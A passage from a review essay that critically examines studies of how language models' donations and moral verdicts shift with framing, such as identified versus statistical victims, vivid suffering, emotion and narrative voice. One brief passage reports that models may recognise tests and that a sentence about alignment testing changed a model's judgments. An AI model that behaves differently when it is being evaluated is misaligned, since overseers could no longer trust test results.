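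This problem may also explain the largest gaps in the study. In the tenth experiment, Raiyan compared children from the Appalachian region of the United States, Moldova and Mali with statistics about the same places. The American child, Emily, received $4.08 and the American statistics $2.88 (d = 1.26). For Mali, the gifts were $3.80 and $2.80 (d = 0.99). Both effects were several times larger than in the basic experiment. But the prompt offered the model a chance to help with "the medical treatment described below", and only the texts about individual children described someone receiving treatment. The statistics gave the number of children with treatable illnesses but didn't say what the $5 would pay for.

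Emily received 28 cents more than Rokia, which Raiyan interprets as a slight preference for victims closer to the presumed audience. Raiyan says that one model, GPT-OSS-20B, largely drives the gap. That model gave Emily $4.53 and Rokia $2.76, but if all 16 models count equally, its $1.77 difference contributes only about 11 of the 28 cents. From their profiles, Emily doesn't appear to need the money more, since she weighs 35 pounds and Rokia, who is the same age, weighs 28.

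### The same number of victims, described in more detail

Raiyan's eighth experiment comes closer to using matched pairs, because it keeps the number of victims fixed and varies how much the model learns about them. A single child received $3.33 when unidentified and $3.59 when fully described, an increase of 26 cents. For a group of eight children, detail raised the average from $3.13 to $3.59, an increase of 46 cents. In Kogut and Ritov's experiments on people, identification increased giving only when there was a single victim.

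Even here, some of the added detail is relevant. The short text describes a child whose life is in danger from severe malnutrition and a treatable illness. The long one adds Rokia's age and weight, her braids, and her walks to the village well with her mother. A donor could reasonably respond to her weight, which shows how severe the malnutrition is, but it is much harder to see why her braids should affect a gift. A better pair would give her age and weight in both texts and mention her braids in only one.

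The ninth experiment added facts about a single child in six steps, from a bare mention to a full story. Adding her age raised the average gift by 38 cents, the largest increase of any step. Adding her sex, name and home town then lowered it to $3.27, and the full story raised it again to $3.62. Raiyan says that $3.27 was the lowest average in the experiment, which would mean that a child described as Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Bamako, received no more than a child who was barely mentioned.

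Raiyan suggests that a few personal details make a child seem like a record in a file, and that only a story makes her seem like a person. The experiment doesn't test this. The first step is also hard to interpret because the barest description is "a person in need" in the paper's main text but "a child" in the appendix. If the appendix is right, adding "7-year-old" only made the age more precise. If the main text is right, adding it also introduced the fact that the person was a child, which many people would consider morally important.

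In the eighth experiment, Raiyan also asked the models to rate their distress and compassion. A statistical analysis attributed 27 percent of the effect of identification to distress and 6 percent to compassion. But the models had to state the donation before the ratings, so they may have produced ratings to fit the amount they had just given. Finding out whether anything like distress influences the donation would require intervening on the models' internal states.

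### From one victim to three million

In the seventh experiment, the number of children in danger rose from 1 to 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 3 million. The average gift was $3.29 for one child and $2.38 for 3 million, a fall of 28 percent. A logarithmic curve fitted the gifts better than a straight line. From one child to 3 million, the average gift fell by about 14 cents for each tenfold increase. The number of children explained only 6 percent of the variation in gifts, but it explained 33 percent for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and none for Granite 3.3 8B or Qwen3-235B.

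Raiyan argues that a rational donor would give more as the number of victims rises. But as with the sick child and the group of eight, $5 may buy the same amount of help either way, in which case Granite and Qwen were right to ignore the number. Giving less would make sense if each dollar bought less as the crisis grew, perhaps because food became scarce and expensive. The prompts don't mention this, so the models that gave less may have assumed it or simply responded less to large numbers.

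The first step also changed whether victims were named. The text about one victim named her as Amara, aged six, while the example for 100,000 described a crowd of unnamed children. Losing the name may therefore explain some of the fall in gifts. In another version, Raiyan made the largest numbers easier to picture, for example by adding that 100,000 children would fill a large football stadium. This raised gifts somewhat at 100,000 and 3 million but did not stop the decline.

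A better test of scope sensitivity changes how many people the model's own choice would save. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this with models that process images as well as text. The model could act to save some people, but others would die as a result, and the ratio of lives saved to lives lost ranged from 1:10 to 10:1. When the dilemmas appeared as text, Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10 percent of the time at the worst ratio and 60 percent at the best. Most models showed the same S-shaped rise, which largely remained when a caption described the scene in more detail. When the dilemmas appeared as images, the models' choices often hardly varied with the ratio.

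So models that read text can respond to numbers when the numbers change what an action achieves. The result for images matters for charity appeals, which often include photographs. But a model shown a dilemma as a picture must also infer the facts from it, and it may miscount the people.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how much models value different numbers of lives by fitting a logarithmic curve:

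U(N) = a + b ln N

U is the value that the model's choices imply for saving N people from a given group, a is the starting value for that group, and b measures how strongly the model responds to the number of people. On this curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much value as going from 100,000 to a million. The researchers used such curves to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries, and reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

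Weak scope sensitivity can make these exchange rates look extreme. Suppose two groups have the same b. The model is indifferent between N₁ people from the first and N₂ from the second when

a₁ + b ln N₁ = a₂ + b ln N₂, so N₁ / N₂ = e^((a₂ − a₁)/b)

If the starting values differ by 1 and b is 0.5, one person in the favoured group counts as much as about seven in the other. If b is 0.2, the ratio is about 148 to one. The model's preference between one person from each group is the same in both cases, but in the second it responds less to numbers, so many more people are needed to offset that preference. The exchange rate may also depend on the prompt. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' rankings of countries changed with the deployment setting, so a figure from one setting may not describe the model in general.

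People's moral judgments can depend more on the share of a group that dies than on the number of deaths. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) found a different pattern in a game where models decided whether to give part of their money to a partner. The prompt gave the number of participants who had complained about the partner and a total population of 40, 200 or 1,000. Five complaints are 12.5 percent of the smallest population and 0.5 percent of the largest. The models' decisions changed with the number of complaints, but population size had no detectable additional effect. Because the game concerned a partner's reputation rather than deaths, the clinic test would still need a version that changes the number of users while keeping the twelve deaths fixed.

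### Lessons, comparisons and instructions to reason

Five of Raiyan's experiments were designed to change the gap between gifts to the child and gifts to the statistical victims. In one, some models first read a lesson that the original researchers had given people, about the tendency to react more strongly to particular victims. The lesson increased the child's advantage from 36 cents to 54 cents, because gifts to the statistical victims fell by 18 cents and gifts to the child did not change.

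This pattern is nearly the opposite of the human result, although Raiyan says it is a close replication. In *Sympathy and callousness*, the lesson cut gifts to Rokia by more than half and almost closed the gap. Raiyan's summary of remedies also conflicts with the detailed results, listing the lesson as reducing d from 0.35 to 0.19. The summary appears to combine two different measurements, since 0.35 is close to the 36-cent gap before the lesson and 0.19 is the fall in gifts to the statistical victims in standard deviations.

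A stronger instruction described the preference for identified victims as irrational and told the model to be consistent and give where its money would do most good. The gap was still d = 0.27, compared with 0.35 and 0.30 after two neutral versions of the lesson, and the three did not differ significantly. However, each model saw only one appeal at a time, so it could not compare how much it would give in response to each, and its only alternative to donating was to keep the money.

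Raiyan also let the models divide $5 between Rokia and a general fund for the wider food crisis. On average, they gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept the rest. Raiyan's summary credits this side-by-side comparison with halving the effect, from d = 0.14 to d = 0.07. But the second figure compares gifts to Rokia alone with an average from the combined condition, so it doesn't measure how the models treated the two causes when they saw both. Seeing both appeals lowered the gift to Rokia by 47 cents, but the gap between the causes widened from $0.16 when models saw one appeal at a time to $1.19 when they divided the money.

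In another experiment, models first answered either arithmetic problems or questions about feelings. Gifts to the child averaged $2.84 after the arithmetic and $3.35 after the questions about feelings, while gifts to the statistical victims hardly differed. Raiyan concludes that arithmetic reduces the effect by 84 percent. Every model did one exercise or the other, so that figure is relative to the effect after the questions about feelings, and the experiment can't show whether arithmetic reduces the effect that models show without any exercise.

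The most surprising results came from asking models to reason before they answered.

| Instruction | Gift to child | Gift to statistical victims | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Standard step-by-step reasoning | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Reasoning about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian reasoning | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Raiyan proposes that a model reasoning step by step writes one sympathetic sentence after another, and that these lead it to give more. This is possible, but Raiyan did not analyse the written reasoning to check. The proposal also doesn't explain why the gap was smaller when the instruction mentioned feelings than when it did not.

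The standard instruction may also have given the model a practical reason to favour the child. It asked the model to consider the impact of its donation, how many people it could help and the most effective use of the money, and only the child's appeal promised that the donation would have a particular effect. Raiyan could test both explanations by adding the same promise to the statistical appeal and reading what the models wrote.

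The utilitarian instruction was to consider lives saved per dollar, cost-effectiveness and total welfare. It removed the average gap mainly by raising gifts to the statistical victims by 40 cents. Neither arithmetic nor the lesson had raised those gifts in people. This is the most promising of Raiyan's remedies if the aim is to get models to give more to people in large crises.

Raiyan recommends a system prompt (a standing instruction that the developer adds before any request) telling the model to consider impact per dollar, the number of beneficiaries and cost-effectiveness. This is reasonable for charities that have already decided to maximise the good they do per dollar, but it would settle part of the clinic question in advance. A council might think that certain death for twelve known patients is worse than small risks for many people, and a model given this prompt would probably put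 little weight on that concern.

### Training and reasoning as explanations

Raiyan argues that training on human preferences amplifies the identifiable victim effect. People who rate a model's answers may reward sympathetic ones, so the model learns to respond strongly to a sad story. The main evidence is that Llama 3 70B's effect size (d) rose from 0.47 in the base model to 1.38 after instruction tuning.

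The change is small in dollars. The base model gave the child 86 cents more than the statistical victims, and the tuned model gave her 99 cents more. d tripled mainly because the pooled standard deviation fell from about $1.83 to $0.72. With the base model's standard deviation, the tuned model's gap would have given a d of about 0.54. The $5 limit may hide a larger difference, though, because the tuned model always gave the child the full amount. A test with a $50 budget would show whether it does.

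The other base and tuned pair, Llama 3 8B, doesn't allow a useful comparison because the tuned version gave $5 to everyone and the base version produced too few usable answers. Raiyan also cites the much larger effect in GPT-OSS-120B than in GPT-OSS-20B, but those models differ in size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of preference training. Raiyan acknowledges that the comparisons between base and tuned models are only suggestive, because such models can differ in other ways. One usable pair with a 13-cent difference is very weak evidence for a general claim about training.

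Raiyan also divides the models into instruction-tuned ones, which show a strong effect, and reasoning specialists, which reverse it. The two GPT-OSS models don't fit this division. Raiyan lists both as instruction-tuned, but *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) describes GPT-OSS-20B as a reasoning model, and the larger GPT-OSS model is one too. The larger model showed the second-biggest effect in the study, while the smaller one showed no statistically significant effect.

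DeepSeek's V3 and R1 provide better evidence that training a model to reason changes its gifts, because the company built both from the same base model and trained R1 to reason at length. V3 gave the child 71 cents more than the statistical victims, and R1 gave her 30 cents less. But R1 treated them equally at temperature zero, and one pair can't show that reasoning usually has this effect. Telling models to reason step by step increased the average gap, so training them to reason may have a different effect.

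### Aid requests with different causes

A model that distributes aid usually has to compare several individual requests. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on this task, including GPT-5.4, which is newer than the OpenAI models in Raiyan's study. The models read requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, and rated them, ranked them or divided $10,000 among them.

The requests were handwritten and differed in why the person needed money. In one set, someone who couldn't pay the rent had lost a job because of weak sales, had quit to look for better work, or had missed shifts because of drinking. Another version added that the person had started treatment and had been sober for more than 30 days. When models divided the money, people with an external cause received $469 more on average than people who had made an unfortunate choice, who received $691 more than people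 with a stigmatised cause such as alcoholism. Mentioning treatment or a similar effort to change added $795.

These are responses to different facts, so they aren't framing effects. But they show how much a personal story can matter even when it doesn't make the need more vivid. If the clinic briefing mentioned that the retired bus driver had smoked for forty years, a model might give his death less weight. The bare number wouldn't include that fact. Lukk points out that people often judge need this way, but doubts that models should copy them.

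Names, which Lukk used to suggest a person's race and sex, made much less difference. Models rated requests with Asian names slightly higher than those with White names when scoring one request at a time, but ranked them slightly lower when comparing several.

The racial gap was also smaller when the comparison was obvious. When requests differed only in names that suggested different races, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. The models may have recognised the first format as a test for bias, or they may have followed the sensible rule that identical needs deserve equal help. Lukk notes that this rule should also apply when the comparison is harder to spot.

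The models in Raiyan's experiments may also have recognised the test, because Rokia's appeal comes from a famous study and nearly all the models could define the effect it tests. Knowing about a test can change a model's answers. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reported that adding one sentence about testing the model for alignment with human values changed its judgments about starting a war. New appeals about invented children would make models less likely to recognise the experiment.

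### Choosing between patients

Models treat a patient's responsibility differently when the resource is an organ. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models cases in which two patients needed the same kidney and one patient's drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet might have contributed to the illness. On a five-point scale of how responsible that patient was for the behaviour, people's ratings averaged 4.42 and the models' averaged 4.43.

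Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient. The models usually chose random allocation, with the explanation that deciding by past behaviour would be unfair. With extended reasoning, most model families assigned more responsibility, but their allocations moved, if anything, further towards chance. The models' random choices therefore don't seem to come from a failure to consider responsibility.

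This result appears to conflict with Lukk's finding that models give less money to people who caused their own problems, but differences between the tasks could explain it. A model can divide $10,000 unequally and still help everyone, whereas only one patient can get the kidney. Hosseini and colleagues also offered random choice as an option and asked whether it was fair to use the patient's behaviour. Their result may be the better guide for the clinic, where the council must close or keep the service. But a council that decided at random would seem to be avoiding its job, so the models' preference for random choice would be of little use.

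*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference for equal treatment when 11 models judged 208 rare-disease cases. Each case offered two medically defensible actions that served different values, such as a patient's wishes and a fair use of resources. All the models tended to favour fairness, which they usually interpreted as equal shares rather than priority for the sickest patients. An equal share may be too small to help anyone, and a model that favours equal shares could overlook one patient's urgent need even after reading a detailed description of it.

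The models favoured fairness most when a committee made the decision. They gave more weight to what was best for the patient when a doctor or medical team decided, and to the patient's wishes when the patient decided. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as an effect of framing. However, they sorted existing cases by decision-maker instead of changing the decision-maker within the same case. Committees may face different problems, such as sharing out scarce places in a drug trial.

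Blandfort and colleagues used a more controlled design for a triage question about a mass accident. The model chose which of two queues to treat first: seven patients who had come by private ambulance from a residential community, or 15 who had walked from a bus terminal. The patients stayed the same, while an added sentence said which queue the chief of emergency medicine preferred. The clinic test could likewise keep the twelve life stories fixed and change only whether a council committee, the clinic's doctors or the patients themselves decide.

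### Choices that cost the model something

Giving away an imaginary $5 costs a model nothing. *HarvestBench* (2026) gave models a task in which kindness used up a resource they needed. Each model controlled a vehicle and, when an animal was in the way, could drive over it or spend fuel to swerve. The researchers varied the cost in fuel and estimated how strongly the model responded:

log E[y] = α + ε log f + log n

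Here y is the number of animals the model killed or spared, E[y] is its expected value, f is the fuel cost, n is the number of animals the model met, and α is a constant. The elasticity, ε, is roughly the percentage change in killings or rescues when the fuel cost rises by 1 percent. If ε for rescues is −0.5, a 10 percent rise in fuel cost reduces rescues by about 5 percent.

For rescues, the elasticity was between −1 and 1 in every model, so behaviour changed by a smaller percentage than the cost did. This could reflect a strong priority on sparing animals or a failure to take the cost into account. A model that always swerves has an elasticity of zero, but the number of rescues distinguishes it from a model that merely overlooks the cost. Raiyan's experiments could use this approach by giving the model a fixed budget for several appeals, so that every dollar for Rokia would leave less for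 a later appeal.

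## Experiments that rewrite a dilemma: vivid suffering, emotion and point of view

In the donation experiments, the description changed how much money a model gave. Other researchers start from a dilemma with fixed options, rewrite part of the text and check whether the model changes its verdict. These dilemmas are closer to the clinic case, where the council can only close the clinic or keep it open. The rewrites describe suffering more vividly, give the narrator a different mood or tell the story in another voice.

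### Adding suffering to a dilemma

Sauter and Schirmer built their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, from 680 difficult dilemmas that Scherrer and colleagues published in 2023. They kept only dilemmas in which exactly one of the two actions breaks a moral rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law". They had GPT-4o write up to three new versions of each and reviewed the results by hand. The final set has 302 dilemmas, 138 of which have a version with vivid suffering.

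In one dilemma, a criminal gang is holding hostages at an unknown location, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The model chooses whether to kill the leader or refuse. The table shows the three rewrites of this case and the average effect of each kind of rewrite across the dataset, in percentage points towards breaking the rule.

| Kind of rewrite | Change to the hostage dilemma | Shift in models | Shift in people |
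|---|---|---|---|
| Stated consequences | Killing the leader "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang" | 9 to 10 | 8.3 |
| Vivid suffering | "terrified screams and desperate pleas for help breaking through the recording" | 6 to 7 | 10.5 |
| Relationship | The hostages are "your family" | 5 to 6 | 12.2 |

Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 instruction-tuned models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and collected 60 answers to each version from each model. Most individual shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points. Vivid descriptions of suffering increased rule-breaking by an average of 6.9 points across all 138 dilemmas, calculated from their breakdown by moral rule, and by about 6.5 points across the 108 dilemmas that have all three rewrites, calculated from their breakdown by company. With an average shift, a model that broke the rule in 30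 percent of its answers would break it in about 37 percent when the suffering was described vividly. The shift was smaller when the rule was "do not kill" (4.7 points) than when it was "do your duty" (8.5 points).

An average of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. With 60 answers per version, random variation can easily move the result for one dilemma by 9 points, but this falls to less than 1 point for the average of 138 dilemmas.

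A more serious worry is that most models usually follow the rule before any edits. If a model breaks it 10 percent of the time, that rate can rise much further than it can fall, so even meaningless edits might raise the average. But DeepSeek's models broke the rule about 47 percent of the time before any edits, and describing the suffering vividly still shifted that rate by 6.9 points.

Refusals could also create a false shift. When a model gave no valid answer to a dilemma in one of the question formats, Sauter and Schirmer counted this as a 50 percent chance of breaking the rule. A model that had always followed the rule and then refused to answer the distressing version would seem to shift towards breaking it. For most models, refusals and invalid answers made up less than 5 percent of the total, so they can account for only a small part of the average shift.

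Some dilemmas differed sharply from the average. In one about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, adding a mention of "sleepless nights and anxiety" completely reversed the choice of some GPT-4-series and Claude models. In dilemmas about assisted death, people responded to descriptions of agony, but most models did not. Models' choices also hardly shifted when the dilemma contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, although people's choices shifted a great deal. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that safety training and instruction-following training explain these exceptions, but they did not test this.

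### New facts in the added words

Sauter and Schirmer were also able to strengthen or weaken these shifts by altering the internal activity of one small model. Whether a developer should weaken them depends on whether the added words contain a reason to change the verdict.

The vivid version of the hostage dilemma mentions a recording, which the original doesn't, and the recording is evidence that the hostages were alive and terrified when someone made it. A reader might reasonably conclude that a rescue is more urgent or more likely to succeed. A matched pair would mention the recording and the hostages' fear in both versions and describe the screams in only one.

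The rewrite about consequences changes the facts even more clearly. In the original, the only stated benefit of killing the leader is the rescue. The rewrite adds that the killing could prevent further crimes. A larger benefit is an ordinary reason to reconsider, so the largest of the three shifts in models is also the easiest to justify. Replacing strangers with "your family" changes who is in danger, and many people think they owe more to their family.

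The vivid versions are also longer, averaging 49 words compared with 36 for the originals. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no control versions with irrelevant edits, so we can't tell how much of the shift adding text of similar length would have caused by itself. Length can't explain everything, though, because the relationship rewrites added only one or two words and still shifted the models' answers by 5 to 6 points.

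The versions add only suffering that breaking the rule would relieve. None describes the gang leader begging for mercy. Research on people suggests that it matters whose suffering is described. Sauter and Schirmer cite Bartels (2008), where vivid descriptions of the harm an action does made people more likely to follow the rule, and Doerflinger and Gollwitzer (2020), where more intense descriptions of the victims' suffering had the opposite effect. A version with the leader's pleas would show whether models respond to vivid suffering in general.

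In the clinic case, the life stories support keeping the clinic open, which is also the option that avoids causing deaths. Vividness and caution would favour the same option there, but they favour opposite options in Contextual MoralChoice, so a tester can't use the average of 6 to 7 points to predict the result for the clinic.

### Comparing the shifts with people's

The human figures come from 132 volunteers, mostly young Europeans, who answered questions about 20 of the dilemmas. Like the models, each person saw only one version of each dilemma. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that people respond most to relationships and emotion, while most models respond most to stated consequences.

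The ranking for people is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval is 5 to 19 points for relationships, 4 to 18 for vivid suffering and 4 to 13 for consequences, so the three effects could easily be the same size. Participants were also told to go with their gut feeling, which may have strengthened the effect of emotion. The models' averages come from the whole dataset, not the same 20 dilemmas. The human interval for vivid suffering includes the models' average, so this experiment can't show that vivid suffering shifts models' verdicts less than people's.

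Sauter and Schirmer also asked whether models that agree with people about the original dilemmas change their verdicts in the same cases as people. They sorted the original dilemmas by whether most answers favored breaking the rule, most favored following it or opinion was divided. By this measure, models agreed with people on 30 to 65 percent of the dilemmas. To compare the shifts, Sauter and Schirmer calculated a rank correlation, which is high when the dilemmas that change people's verdicts most also change the model's most.

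| Model | Agreement on original dilemmas | Correlation of shifts after vivid suffering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 45% | −0.12 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B | 35% | 0.61 |

They conclude that agreement on the original dilemmas does not imply agreement on the shifts. OpenHermes, for example, agreed with people on only about a third of the original dilemmas but matched their response to suffering better than any other model. Across all 22 models, though, the published figures give a correlation between the two kinds of agreement of about 0.47 for vivid suffering and about 0.42 for stated consequences. Agreement on the original dilemmas is thus a weak guide to a model's shifts, and a tester who wants to know how a model responds to the life stories has to include them in the test.

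### A narrator who feels joy or remorse

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) changed the feelings of the person who acts, but not the descriptions of the victims. They used 4,678 short descriptions of situations that divide opinion, taken from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used. GPT-5.1 then wrote one version of each with a positive emotion and one with a negative emotion. In one situation, the narrator is buying a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting a shelter dog, and feels joy in one version and remorse in the other. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7.

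| Model | Shift with positive emotion | Shift with negative emotion | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 2.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 1.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 0.05 |

The gap in the last column is a better measure than either shift alone. Many of the originals are fragments, such as "completely cutting my teenage daughter from the internet", and the rewriting turned them into full first-person sentences. That change alone could raise or lower a rating, but it happened in both emotional versions, so subtracting one shift from the other should cancel most of its effect.

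Positive emotions produced higher ratings than negative ones in every model, and the gap was largest in the two smallest models. Gemini 3 Flash's average rating barely changed because rises and falls in individual situations cancelled out. Its shifts had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so individual ratings often moved by about a point, though some of this movement may be chance.

Some emotions had the opposite of the expected effect. Remorse is unpleasant but made an action more acceptable to the models, while relief is pleasant but made it less acceptable. Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse signals an admission of wrongdoing, and that relief implies the narrator knew there was something to worry about. If so, the models are making inferences that a sensible reader would also make.

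The wording sometimes gave them a motive as well as a mood, because one of the four sentence patterns was "Out of [emotion]". Someone who cuts off a daughter's internet access out of compassion has a better reason than someone who does it out of anger, and many people think that motives affect how acceptable an act is. Compassion had the largest positive effect of any emotion. Saim and Jiang could distinguish the effect of mood from that of motive by reporting the results for "Out of compassion" and "Feeling compassion" separately.

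A second dataset gives better evidence of mistakes. It contains 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four that differ by only a few words. For example, the narrator may reasonably expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is their anniversary, but not because the narrator cheated on him. Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to all four claims in a group. The ratings might all rise or fall, but the reasonable claims should still score higher than the unreasonable ones.

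Negative emotions reversed this order in 20 percent of groups for Llama 3.1 8B and 19 percent for Qwen-3-8B, compared with 3 percent for GPT-5.1 and 4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Remorse makes sense after cheating but is puzzling on an anniversary, so adding it could narrow the difference between the claims for a good reason, though it is harder to think of a good reason for reversing their order.

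Saim and Jiang also asked four people to rate 100 of the Reddit situations. Their average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with positive emotions and 4.07 with negative ones, so they didn't show the pattern seen in the models. But the four disagreed considerably, with negative emotions lowering one person's average by 0.26 points and raising another's by 0.85. Each person also rated all three versions of every situation and could notice that only the emotion had changed, while the models rated each version separately. Showing each version to different people, as Sauter and Schirmer did, would make the comparison fairer.

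### The same quarrel in another voice

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote full-length stories from the forum, most about quarrels with partners, relatives or friends. The model had to assign fault to the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or answer that it needed more information. They report separate results for small edits, retellings and changes in how the question is asked.

| What changed | Verdicts that flipped |
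|---|---|
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark by the narrator | 10.8% |
| First-person retelling without forum language | 21.3% |
| Third-person retelling | 27.3% |
| Same story, explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
| Same story, instructions in the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Same story, no instructions | 55.0% |

The trivial edits did not shift blame in any particular direction. On average, the two retellings flipped more than three times as many verdicts as the trivial edits did. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva infer that models treat point of view as morally important even when the conflict stays the same.

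But a change of point of view can't explain most of these flips. The original posts are already in the first person, and retelling them in the first person still flipped 21.3 percent of verdicts. That retelling removed the forum's language, and its evaluation used different answer labels and a different question, asking whether the writer was "in the wrong" rather than "the asshole". Someone can be wrong without being an asshole, so a model could answer the two questions differently without contradicting itself. The third-person retelling flipped only 6 percentage points more verdicts than the first-person one, which is the best available estimate of the effect of changing the point of view.

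Even that figure reflects changes other than point of view. The instructions for the third-person version also asked for neutral language and for people to be replaced with roles such as "the main person" and "their partner", which makes the story more abstract as well as more distant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewriting can subtly change who seems to have acted and what they intended.

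Persuasive remarks in which the narrator claimed to be in the right had a surprising effect: they raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points across all the stories. In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which has often made her severely anxious. When his closing question about whether he was wrong was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Saying that other people thought the narrator was wrong raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 points. Both remarks add information, about the narrator's attitude or about other people's opinions, so a model that responds to them isn't necessarily making a mistake.

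Verdicts flipped most often when the model had originally blamed nobody (54.0 percent) or everybody (50.6 percent), compared with 8.9 percent when it had blamed only the other person. This fits van Nuenen and Sachdeva's broader finding that rewriting mostly affects cases where the model is already undecided. The flips often mattered to the person asking, since 58 percent of them changed whether the narrator was to blame.

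The tests that changed the question used 100 original stories, with no rewriting. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts, but only 11 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. With no instructions, the models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice, and the share of replies that put all the blame on the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent.

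The 55 percent flip rate without instructions is probably an overestimate. Another model sorted the free replies into the five verdicts, and it agreed with two human raters only 48 and 56 percent of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 68 percent of the time. The model was much better at judging whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, so the fall in blame is more reliable than the flip rate.

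If similar effects occur in the clinic case, a council that asks for open-ended advice could get a much gentler answer than one that asks for a verdict, even if both send the same briefing.

### A war crimes appeal and a reluctance to act

A sympathetic description does not always change a model's verdict. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, adapted from an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The materials came from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). Posner and Saran produced four versions by varying whether the text portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

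GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent, and the sympathetic portrayal had little effect. Law students had responded similarly, but the 31 United States federal judges in the earlier experiment had responded more to sympathy than to precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, but none worked. They call it a formalist judge, meaning one who applies legal rules strictly. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* contrasts this with a realist approach, in which fairness or sympathy also influences the decision.

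This is good evidence that an appealing portrait doesn't automatically change a model's decision, but it comes from one legal case and doesn't show that GPT-4o ignores vivid suffering in general. A court is supposed to put precedent before sympathy for the defendant, while no comparable authority settles the dilemmas in Contextual MoralChoice. Sauter and Schirmer tested four other OpenAI models, including the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and vivid suffering moved them by 8.2 points on average.

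A model that ignores sympathy in an appeal also behaves like some groups of people but not others. Judges in Brazil and Poland, like the federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, were influenced by something other than the general rule, while the American students followed precedent.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* that models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. Most models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when they were asked about the opposite choice.

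These biases affect how we interpret experiments on vividness. In the hostage dilemma, a model may refuse to kill the leader because it respects the rule or because it is reluctant to act, and vivid suffering could weaken either tendency. In the clinic case, the clinic stays open unless the council acts to close it. A tester could check for a bias toward inaction with a second pair of briefings in which the clinic will close automatically unless the council votes to save it.

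### How concrete the model's own arguments are

If concrete thinking drives a model's verdicts, its arguments might show this. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to harm one person for the benefit of many. Each model first judged the dilemmas alone. Then two or three copies of the model discussed each dilemma for six rounds, and each gave a final rating in private.

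Discussion raised the odds of a higher rating by about 80 percent when the harm was direct and personal, as in the footbridge dilemma, but made no significant difference when the harm was indirect, as in the trolley problem. Human groups are also more willing than individuals to sacrifice one person for many. Research on people had linked such judgments to how abstract or emotional their arguments were, so Keshmirian and colleagues measured these features in the models' text.

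The concreteness of the models' arguments barely correlated with their ratings (0.08, −0.03 and −0.04). Even the largest of these correlations would account for less than 1 percent of the variation in ratings. Emotional language did not explain the effect of discussion either.

One discussion seems to fit the opposite explanation, that abstract language makes a choice seem more acceptable, although the correlations suggest that this was not a general pattern. Two copies of a model considered a parent whom an enemy forces to give up one of two children for experiments. They wrote at length about "moral resilience" and the capacity for "collective growth" but said almost nothing about what would happen to the child. Their private ratings were 7 and 6.

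The result provides little evidence about how a model would respond to the clinic's life stories. Keshmirian and colleagues measured the words models wrote and did not vary how concretely the dilemmas described the victims. A model could read about the bus driver, change its recommendation because of him and then defend the change in general terms about fairness. Testing for this would require giving models concrete and abstract versions of the same dilemma and measuring both their verdicts and their arguments.

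### Why the results differ

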